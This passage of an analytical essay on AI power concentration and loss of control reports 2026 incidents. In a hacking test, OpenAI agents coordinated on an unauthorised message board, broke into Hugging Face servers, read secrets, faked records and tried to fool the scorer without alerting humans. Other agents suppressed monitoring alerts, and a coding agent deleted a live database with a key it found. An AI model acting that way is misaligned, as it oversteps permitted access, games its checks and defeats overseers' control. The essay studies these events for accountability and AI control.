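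Even so, the study can't show whether the users could have managed without the chatbot, because the team chose to measure what happened to people rather than what they were able to do. Under its definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a satellite navigation device isn't disempowered, because they still get where they want to go. That is reasonable as long as the device works. The team did rate users' dependence separately, and found some who asked whether to shower or eat first. But it judged dependence from what people wrote in a single conversation, and did not observe how they coped when the chatbot was unavailable.

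### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey in which power centralisation came second among experts' main worries, also asked for probabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

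For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 80 of them claimed expertise in power centralisation.

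Experts gave power centralisation an average severity of 3.47 out of 5 without new measures, almost level with the three highest risks at 3.49. Their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome was 18% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), or 11% with practical measures. For AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, the closest item on the list to an AI takeover, the figures were about 17% and 9%. The experts therefore considered the two dangers roughly equal, which is evidence against treating either as a fringe concern.

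The 18% covers more than the risk of a permanent dictatorship. The survey defined power centralisation to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it covered growing inequality as well as seizures of power. A catastrophic outcome could be the worldwide collapse of democracy, "authoritarian lock-in", a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. The organisers admit that these may not be equally bad. Lock-in comes closest to a permanent loss of control, but nobody can tell how much of the 18% it accounts for.

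The confidence interval shows how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not how far the experts might be wrong. The organisers warn that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. The survey is good evidence of what specialists believed in late 2025, but it did not measure power itself.

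For the companion study *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of the same 24 risks. Of the 100 largest, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, and almost no company in the sample acknowledged power centralisation. These results show what companies tell the public, which may differ from what they know or do about the risks. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they aren't listed on a stock exchange.

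### Taking the AI away

The best way to find out whether people could manage without AI is to take it away. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials by Liu and others that did this on a small scale. In one, participants worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. The participants then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had an assistant. They also gave up on more problems.

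Unlike the other figures, this one measures how well people work after the assistant is taken away. It suggests that they can quickly lose some of their ability to work without it. But it covers only the first moments without the assistant, and a week of practice might have closed the gap. A fuller test would record whether people recovered completely and how long that took.

Klarna went through something similar by accident. It regained control of its customer service because it could still find people who knew how to do the job. A company that tried to rehire after a generation had left the profession might have nobody to recruit. Recovery therefore depends on skills, staff and rival suppliers outside the organisation, and these can disappear while everything still seems to be working well.

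Bank regulators already check for something like this. Since the 2008 financial crisis, they have required the most important banks to hold extra capital and to be "resolvable", meaning the authorities could wind up a failing bank without bringing down the rest of the system. Chin and colleagues suggest that AI companies should also have obligations that grow with their importance. A regulator could, for example, require a hospital to run for a day without its AI supplier and record which services stopped and how soon they resumed.

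None of the large-scale figures comes from a test of whether people could regain control if they tried. Market shares, wages, household spending, chatbot transcripts and expert surveys are therefore poor evidence either that humanity has already lost control for good or that it could still take control back.

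## The 2026 agent incidents: company failure or loss of control

In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop its own AI agents, which had broken into the computers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the break-in the first publicly known attack that a system of AI agents had designed and carried out by itself. Some people who fear an AI takeover see it as an early example of what they fear, while others see a powerful company that put outsiders at risk without asking them.

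### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through one particular flaw. An agent proves success by submitting a hidden piece of data called a flag. In many of the tasks, though, the flaw can't be used to break in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

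OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

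The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained a flag, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

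Many agents noted in their reasoning that nobody had authorised the attack. One wrote that it was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought the email would amount to manipulating a person. But over 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack. The researchers found at most six that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

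The damage was fairly limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into part of OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other models, datasets or applications that its customers use, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports.

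The figures on motives are less certain than the number of agents. The researchers had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the researchers say they can't rule out that it misled them.

### The case for calling it a warning

A 2024 paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others warned that more capable AI systems would pursue goals in unintended ways and be hard to control. Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure* cites the paper and says the attack has now demonstrated this. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

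Much of the standard argument that AI could take over fits what happened. OpenAI built capable agents that worked for days on their own, and training gave them habits that nobody intended. The company found that during one training run its agents increasingly searched the systems around them for shortcuts, and that some were rewarded for it. The agents then collected things useful for almost any purpose. Of the 100 agents whose motives the researchers examined, 66 were seeking login details or shared computing resources.

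That is instrumental convergence on a small scale. It is also better evidence than the laboratory tests in which experimenters told models to reach a goal "at all costs", because the agents in ExploitGym had instructions to use only the intended flaw. It gives less reason to take comfort, as Thorstad did, in language models' grasp of moral reasons, because some of these agents could explain what was wrong with the attack and still carried on with it.

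The agents were trying to pass a test, however, and showed little sign of seeking power over people. They also did little to preserve themselves. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer, and one with a large computing budget left concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This is only mildly reassuring, since an agent with hundreds of near-identical copies may have little reason to protect itself.

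The attack is harder to dismiss because it was not the work of a few stray agents. In the first week of July, OpenAI had accidentally erased an earlier message board while rebuilding a system that the agents' activity had knocked out, and newly launched agents set up another within days. The tendency came from the model and the way OpenAI had trained it, so deleting the messages did not remove it.

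In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, too, had hacked real systems during testing. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to the blog that answered Chiang, concedes to sceptics that OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual guardrails, that the testing environment may have been badly built, and that AI systems have cheated on tests for years. It still describes the attack as a misaligned AI going rogue. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* similarly complains that OpenAI's own report treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

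### The case against the company

Security specialists have mostly blamed OpenAI. In *When AI ‘Goes Rogue,’ Who Is Accountable?*, Wood writes that the breach "was not a robot rebellion" and that AI had advanced faster than containment, governance and responsibility. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026) also rejects the popular description of AIs as "going rogue", though he agrees that the systems pose risks.

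OpenAI had several warnings before it stopped the tests. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using a message board, but those on call decided the test could continue. The system failed on 4 July, and OpenAI restarted its tests a few days later. The leaders who dealt with that failure didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI began to stop the tests only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

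OpenAI had also left out protections it gives its customers. In later experiments, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran it with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also says that the monitors it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It improved its monitoring after studying this attack, so that result may overstate how well the monitors work.

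This reading connects the attack to concentrated power. OpenAI decided how much risk to run, and part of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say. As the Cloud Security Alliance put it, Hugging Face "never signed up for OpenAI's benchmark risk". Unlike a firm that installs faulty software, Hugging Face had not chosen OpenAI as a supplier and had no contract to rely on. This is the kind of externality that Pinter models.

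The US government intervened in model releases in the summer of 2026. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts that in June the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. But the model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and officials who control only what companies release have little influence over a dangerous internal test.

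OpenAI also had considerable control over what outsiders could learn. It chose the dates that the METR and Redwood researchers examined, agreed with them on seven questions that left out the quality of its safeguards, and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers took no payment, and they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also say that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls. Investigators who depend on such invitations have a reason to be lenient. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* suggested that the law should require companies to admit investigators after serious incidents and give them the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have.

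Calling an agent "rogue" can draw attention away from the human failures that contributed to an incident. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from April. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The agent chose to delete the volume, but people had left the key where the agent could find it.

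### Control before alignment

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) present the most developed middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, an essay from September. They argue that the safety researchers and the security specialists are each partly right.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they deny that companies can simply apply thirty-year-old security practices to AI agents. AI control means restricting and monitoring agents so that they can't do much harm even if they try. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an unsolved problem and think developers will keep up only if they invest in it as agents improve.

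Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the safety researchers that the problem is urgent, but disagree about the remedy. Many safety researchers see the attack as an alignment failure that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan think that alignment alone can't prevent such incidents, and that extra money will probably do more good if it goes to control.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. To cause a catastrophe, an escaped agent would still have to do a particular kind of harm, and people can prepare for each kind. Cyberattacks are the urgent kind, because agents can carry them out without human help. They also want similar defences against biological weapons and military AI.

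Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose that companies be liable for what their agents do. They also want researchers to develop better control methods, engineers to turn the existing ones into usable tools, and companies to reorganise so that staff adopt them. They regard standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a key way to curb the industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things. The events at OpenAI support this last proposal particularly well. Someone there saw the message board in May, and the company has since written clearer rules about when to report such things and who can stop a test.

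Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had to revise some of their earlier views. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, described AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. They now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers that arise during testing. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

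They also say their continuity hypothesis has held up. Under this hypothesis, bad behaviour by AI agents should come to light while the agents are still far from causing serious harm and are poor at hiding what they do. People found out about the July attack before anything terrible happened.

The agents may have been easy to catch because they weren't trying to hide from humans. If so, catching them is weak evidence of how well they could hide from people. METR found that the agents worked hard at concealment, but mainly from the scoring program. At least 96 of the transcripts, all from obvious small tests, contained records that agents had faked. The researchers found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people.

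Later events make the difficulty more serious. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later, it published research finding that more capable models were harder to supervise. Kapoor and Narayanan's cautious optimism therefore depends on control methods improving at least as fast as agents do, and we can't tell from the July attack whether they will. These reports don't refute the case for spending more on control.

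### Who answers for an agent

American officials have shown little willingness to excuse companies because an agent was responsible. In September, Bolt (2026) reported in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson wanted to hold the people behind such systems accountable. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may be narrower. Prosecutors in a hacking case usually have to prove that a person meant to gain access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to attack Hugging Face.

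Ferguson doesn't usually criticise AI developers. Two years earlier he had dissented when the commission penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the commission shouldn't punish the developer of a general-purpose tool just because other people could misuse it. His two positions are consistent, since OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and no customer misuse was involved.

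AI systems have no legal personality, so only people and companies can be defendants. But a company can be responsible for something it doesn't control, as a zoo can be when a tiger escapes. Refusing to treat agents as independent actors therefore settles who should pay and who should have taken more care, but not whether anyone could have stopped the agents at the time.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by a whole community. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that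 it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has yet tested these claims.

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, roughly the value of the computing credits METR estimates its team used in the six-day investigation. Other ways of counting violations could produce a much larger sum. The other remedies are probably a greater threat to OpenAI. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how the company operates and to make it give up any profits from the practices he considers illegal.

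OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out one company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, given what Anthropic and Meta have admitted, but it's less useful as a defence, because if everyone in the industry knew that agents might do this, OpenAI should have been more careful with its own.

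Four days before California sued, nonprofits including Public Citizen had gone further and asked a San Francisco court to halt development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Their suit also relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. It cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

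The two suits need different evidence. California can point to an attack that happened and to statements it considers false, while the nonprofits use predictions to support a claim that companies are acting wrongly now. An executive's warning is decent evidence that he knew of a danger, and a company that knowingly exposes the public to danger is in a worse position than one that couldn't have known. But the warning doesn't establish how likely the disaster is, and a judge would presumably want to know that before halting an industry. The nonprofits' suit also complicates the charge that such warnings lead to regulatory capture, because here the companies' opponents are using them in court.

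### Two causes of one attack

The two main readings differ partly over which cause to name. OpenAI's weak safeguards explain how the agents reached Hugging Face, and the way it had trained them helps explain why they tried. With better containment, the agents would still have attempted the attack, but the log would show only failed attempts. Agents that stopped when a task was impossible would not have attacked Hugging Face, even with poor containment.

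The two causes strengthen each other as grounds for blaming OpenAI. Running the models without its usual protections was more careless the more inclined they were to misbehave. California's case depends on both causes, since its complaint says that OpenAI built models that cheat, deceive monitors and attack others, and that it failed to guard against them.

The two readings conflict only if one is taken as the whole explanation. If poor security were the whole explanation, other companies could avoid such attacks by taking ordinary precautions. That is hard to reconcile with incidents at several companies, although they may all have been careless. A pure failure of alignment would mean that OpenAI's decision to continue after the June alarm hardly mattered, yet OpenAI got a hundredfold drop by changing the instructions and software around the same model.

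The attack also provides some evidence that powerful companies help cause loss of control. OpenAI, a leading developer, skimped on precautions, as the argument about racing predicts. It is less clear whether competition was the reason, since in its published account OpenAI blames missed signals and gaps in coverage. Afterwards it paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold, at what it calls "significant cost", so a company in the race could slow down by itself, at least for a while.

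Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. It aimed to keep the agents apart and away from outside systems, and it failed for weeks, which is a loss of control in the sense that Chin and colleagues use. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses a stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and here it was neither. The attack was moderately harmful and lasted days.

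OpenAI recovered easily, for reasons that might not hold next time. The agents ran on its own computers, so it could end the attack by stopping the test. A large share of the runs, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers identified, had already ended around the start of 12 July, and the researchers don't know why. The attack had weakened a week before OpenAI understood what its agents were doing. The incident didn't show whether people could stop agents that had moved to computers their developer doesn't own, or agents that were trying to stay hidden.

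## How to tell claims about the present from claims about the future

"OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026" is a claim about the past, while "Humanity will lose control of AI" is a prediction. "We are losing control of AI" sounds like a description of the present, but it also implies something about the future. These claims need different evidence, and people who argue about AI often defend one with evidence for another.

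### The disappearing "if"

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes one way to mistake a claim about the future for a claim about the present. Nordmann, a German philosopher, was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at close to the scale of atoms. Enthusiasts hoped it would let people live indefinitely and connect their minds to machines, and ethicists had begun to debate who would have a right to these things. Nordmann noticed that their sentences often began with an "if" but ended by treating the possibility as something that demanded attention now.

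One of his examples is about ageing. It is reasonable to say, "If we could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder." But this easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, although nobody has shown that the research can succeed.

A claim based on a trend can also contain a hidden "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let completely paralysed people spell out words on a computer. Patients could send 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, they might communicate about as fast as speech by 2020. But if the speed rose by the same amount each year, it would reach only 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters, while if it grew by the same factor each year, it would reach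 about 1.4 million bits, or nearly 180,000 letters. People speak at perhaps 750 letters a minute, so neither calculation supports the 2020 prediction.

A bad argument for a forecast is not evidence that the forecast is false. The prediction here held up better than the reasoning behind it. In 2023, two research teams reported brain implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation.

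Nordmann also objects to a shift in the burden of proof. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that nobody could safely assume human-level AI wouldn't exist by 2050, so people should consider that it might. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out isn't enough reason to take it seriously. He was right about the logic, but Bostrom's scenario looks much less remote now.

Nordmann accepts some conditional claims. He contrasts these examples with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues at its current rate. People responded by asking whether the trend was real and how to stop it, not by working out an ethics for life under water. A useful conditional claim prompts people to check whether its condition holds now.

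His other complaint is that ethical concern is scarce and people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures. This is an early form of the argument that takeover warnings distract from present harms. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She thinks people should put their effort where it protects or creates the most value. Like Price, she thinks a bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it's very unlikely.

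Roache has the stronger argument about priorities, because it may be too late to prepare for a dangerous technology once it exists. But her reply doesn't justify dropping the "if" from a claim about the future. People can prepare for an unlikely disaster and still call it unlikely, just as they can buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down.

Other philosophers have looked for a middle position. Grunwald accepts speculation about future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, though he wouldn't call the result applied ethics. Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, argues that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the more theoretical the inquiry should stay. This is sensible advice about detailed rules, since a safety standard for a machine nobody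 can describe would probably be useless. But it is too strict for general precautions, because developers can keep the ability to shut a system down without knowing exactly how it might go wrong.

### Calling the present a catastrophe

The reverse mistake is to describe a real injustice in the words used for the predicted disaster. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, attributes a clear example to Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal. She reportedly said at a conference that nobody has to wait a decade for a machine that wipes out humanity, because "AI is already killing us today". Her examples were concentrated power, disinformation, surveillance and unemployment. Here "killing" is mostly a figure of speech. Unemployment can shorten lives, but it isn't about to cause human extinction, which is what the word means in the warning she was answering.

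People can call the present a catastrophe as a moral judgement, without predicting anything. Nordmann mentions the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who thinks the habit of seeing human beings as technical systems to be improved is already a catastrophe, whether or not a physical disaster follows. A reader can accept or reject that moral judgement, but it would be a mistake to use it as evidence that the physical disaster is coming, or that it has already come and there is nothing left to fear.

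Both mistakes leave out the time people still have to act. Dropping the "if" from a claim about the future makes the outcome seem inevitable, and saying that the machines have already won makes it seem too late to act. British publishers who believed that Google had already won would have had little reason to want a regulator's help.

### Near, medium and long term

People usually separate claims about the present from claims about the future by sorting AI issues according to how soon they will arise. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) describes two camps that had formed around this division. "Presentists" wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI, while "futurists" wanted to focus on AI that could transform the world. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, a presentist, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying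 about overpopulation on Mars.

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) added a medium-term period between near-term and long-term AI, hoping that people focused on either one would find something in it to care about. The periods are hard to separate because "near-term" can refer to at least six things: the date, how feasible the AI is, how certain people are about it, how capable it is, how large its effects are, and how urgent it is. Baum defines near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that exists or that developers can build without a major breakthrough. He defines long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and places medium-term AI between the two.

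Baum acknowledges that these definitions have odd results. The American air force has flown the B-52H bomber since the 1960s and plans to keep it until the 2050s. A present-day AI system installed in it and never replaced would still be near-term AI thirty years from now. Meanwhile, long-term AI could arrive within a few years. Christiano's three-year forecast is about AI that Baum would define as long-term, but someone who hears only that label will probably think of the next century.

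*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) gives an example of the confusion this causes. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. Two of Bostrom's defenders pointed out that his argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and tractable it was to work on the risk at that time.

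They propose replacing the split with four separate questions:

1. Capabilities: does the issue arise from current AI or from much more advanced AI?
2. Impacts: do the effects come immediately or much later?
3. Certainty: how well do people understand the issue?
4. Extremity: how large could the effects be?

Each answer can fall anywhere on a scale, which leaves room for a kind of problem that is easy to miss under the old labels: lasting damage from today's AI. For instance, an unfair algorithm might deepen inequality in ways that are hard to undo decades later. Prunkl and Whittlestone focus most of their own research on such problems because others had neglected them.

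The scheme clearly improves on a single scale from near-term to long-term, but it was designed to sort research topics, which can't be true or false. "Power concentration" can sit at one point on the chart while people make many claims about it, some well supported and others not.

### Observable doesn't mean important

El Louadi sorts risks by evidence rather than by time. Level 1 ("observable") contains job losses, biased AI and power concentration. Level 2 ("speculative") contains misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, the process that would cause an intelligence explosion. El Louadi concludes that governments should focus on Level 1, and that Level 2 diverts attention to science fiction.

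Some of the table's entries don't fit their headings neatly. The entry for job losses lists more than 300 million jobs as "at risk", which is a projection. The entry for power concentration gives four firms' share of computing power as 90%, for which the text cites a speech. Stead and Hobbs's lower figure for three firms could be consistent with it. Either figure may be right, but placing a figure in the "observable" row doesn't show that anyone has observed it.

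Both Level 2 entries under "current impact" read "none observed", a claim about November 2025. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack provided new evidence about agents that ignore their limits, though it wasn't a case of misaligned superintelligence. A year after the paper, Amodei was proposing that companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. El Louadi accepts that data up to 2025 don't rule out faster progress later, so the table needs a date.

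El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical that one will happen soon. This would be good evidence if believers had expected one during those years. But for most of that time computers were far too weak to redesign themselves, so believers and sceptics alike would have predicted none.

The larger problem is inferring that a harm is more important because it is observable. Suppose a town has potholes that cost drivers £200,000 a year and a dam with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year. A failure would kill 5,000 people, so the expected loss is five lives a year. A record of observed harms would list the potholes and correctly show "none observed" for the flood every year until the dam broke, yet most people would want the town to inspect the dam.

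Observability matters for choosing what to do, because people usually know better how to fix a problem they can already see and might spend money badly on an unfamiliar one. El Louadi has a fair point that rules are harder to design for systems that don't exist yet. But how easy a problem is to work on, how good the evidence for it is, and how much harm it could do are separate matters, and sorting problems into two levels can't represent all three.

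### Sorting sentences

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. Each part can be wrong independently of the others. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, they could correct their prediction about companies' precautions and still recommend that society build up its defences.

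The same division applies to El Louadi's argument. Stating a share of computing power is a description, calling something "at risk" is a prediction, and saying "governments should concentrate on Level 1" is a prescription. Even if the description and prediction are accurate, they don't establish the prescription, which also depends on what people value and what else they could do with the money.

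In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) divide premises more finely, into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. They used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where the two sides first disagreed.

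On existential risk, about 40% of these points were causal claims and 26% were forecasts. Only 19% were current facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. One comparison was between the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks people can manage the risk, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

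Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and language models sorted the arguments. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but they were checking the models' extraction of the arguments rather than the sorting. If the result is roughly right, more statistics about today's AI industry will do little to settle the dispute about existential risk.

The study also found that speakers stated 95% of their forecasts openly but left unspoken about a third of their causal claims and about two-fifths of their definitions and value judgements. This suggests looking for a hidden step among those last three kinds of claim. For example, someone who says "three companies dominate AI, so we are losing our freedom" has stated a fact and a conclusion, but not what connects them.

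### From influence to catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that power concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who says it leads to one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That applies even if the AI does exactly what its operators want.

The analysis also separates people's present influence from their chance of keeping or regaining it. It writes H(t) for how much effective influence people have at time t, from 0 to 1, and defines

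Q = P(people avoid permanent loss of influence, given a hazardous process)

Nobody can reliably measure H or Q, and the analysis gives no numbers for them. The distinction is still useful because one can be low while the other is high. Spaniards had very little say over their government in 1970, under the dictator Francisco Franco, so H was low, but eight years later they approved a democratic constitution. Citizens who vote freely today might have a high H and a low Q if their government were about to give AI systems control of the police and army that nobody could take back. Someone who reports a low H as a low Q is treating a present injustice as permanent.

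The analysis doesn't tell people to ignore dangers they can't prove. It proposes that researchers measure steps along the way, such as how often people detect a given dangerous behaviour in time and how often they then manage to stop it. Researchers could therefore make progress even if, as a critic might object, nobody can prove that a loss is permanent until it is far too late. In the July attack, OpenAI missed several warnings but stopped its agents easily once it tried. Estimating how often each outcome happens would take careful records of many such incidents.

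The argument that humans could lose control of AI becomes more speculative as it proceeds. The analysis distinguishes observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations from them, and existential outcomes, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the next. For example, agents broke into another company's servers, which is an observation. The claim that more capable agents could do so without anyone noticing is an extrapolation, and the claim that people would never regain control concerns an existential outcome.

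### Six questions

These schemes can be combined into one procedure. The reader first splits a sentence into its separate claims, then asks six questions about each.

1. **Who holds the power?** The answer should be a person, a company, a state or an AI system. If a company can still give its AI orders and change it, the claim is about power concentration and not loss of control in the narrow sense.
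2. **At what date?** A year or a period will do. "Already", "soon" and "long-term" won't.
3. **What capability does the claim assume?** It may need only existing AI, or it may need AI that can replace most workers or defeat an army.
4. **By what mechanism?** This means the steps from the capability to the result, including how influence turns into harm.
5. **Can people reverse it?** A good answer says who could do so, how long it would take and what might stop them.
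6. **What observation today would count against it?** If there is none, the claim may be a definition or a value judgement, or a prediction that nobody can test yet.

The answers to the six questions show what kind of claim it is. A claim about a past or present date that assumes only existing AI is a description, and records or measurements can usually settle it. A claim that something will follow if a stated condition is met is conditional. It doesn't assert that the condition is met, and the evidence for it has to concern whether the condition would lead to the result. A claim that something will happen, with a date or a probability, is a forecast. A claim about what people should do is a prescription, and the six questions can test only the factual claims behind it.

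### Four examples

The table applies the questions to four sentences:

- **A.** "Three companies supply 88% of the language model services that businesses buy through APIs."
- **B.** "Platforms have already taken control."
- **C.** "If AI replaces workers, states will stop answering to citizens."
- **D.** "If AI development continues as fast as possible, there is about a 50% chance of an AI takeover within three years."

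The last is a paraphrase of Christiano's forecast from November 2026.

| Question | A. Market share | B. Platforms | C. Workers and states | D. Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power? | Three companies | Platform companies | Governments, and perhaps the owners of AI | AI systems |
| At what date? | Late 2025 | Some time in the past | None given | By November 2029 |
| What capability? | Existing AI | Existing technology | AI that can do most jobs, including those of soldiers and police | AI that can defeat attempts to stop it |
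| By what mechanism? | None given | Others need the platforms to reach the public | Governments need people's work and taxes less | None given in the sentence |
| Can people reverse it? | Often, by switching supplier | Sometimes, through regulators | Perhaps, if elections still work | Hardly, once it has happened |
| What would count against it? | A better count of sales | A platform that has to obey a regulator | Governments that need little tax from citizens but still answer to them | Highly capable models that reliably accept correction |

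Sentence A is a fairly straightforward description. Someone who adds "so three companies control our future" is making a second claim, about a later date, without giving a mechanism. The 88% doesn't support that claim without an account of what the companies could make people do and why customers, rivals and governments couldn't stop them.

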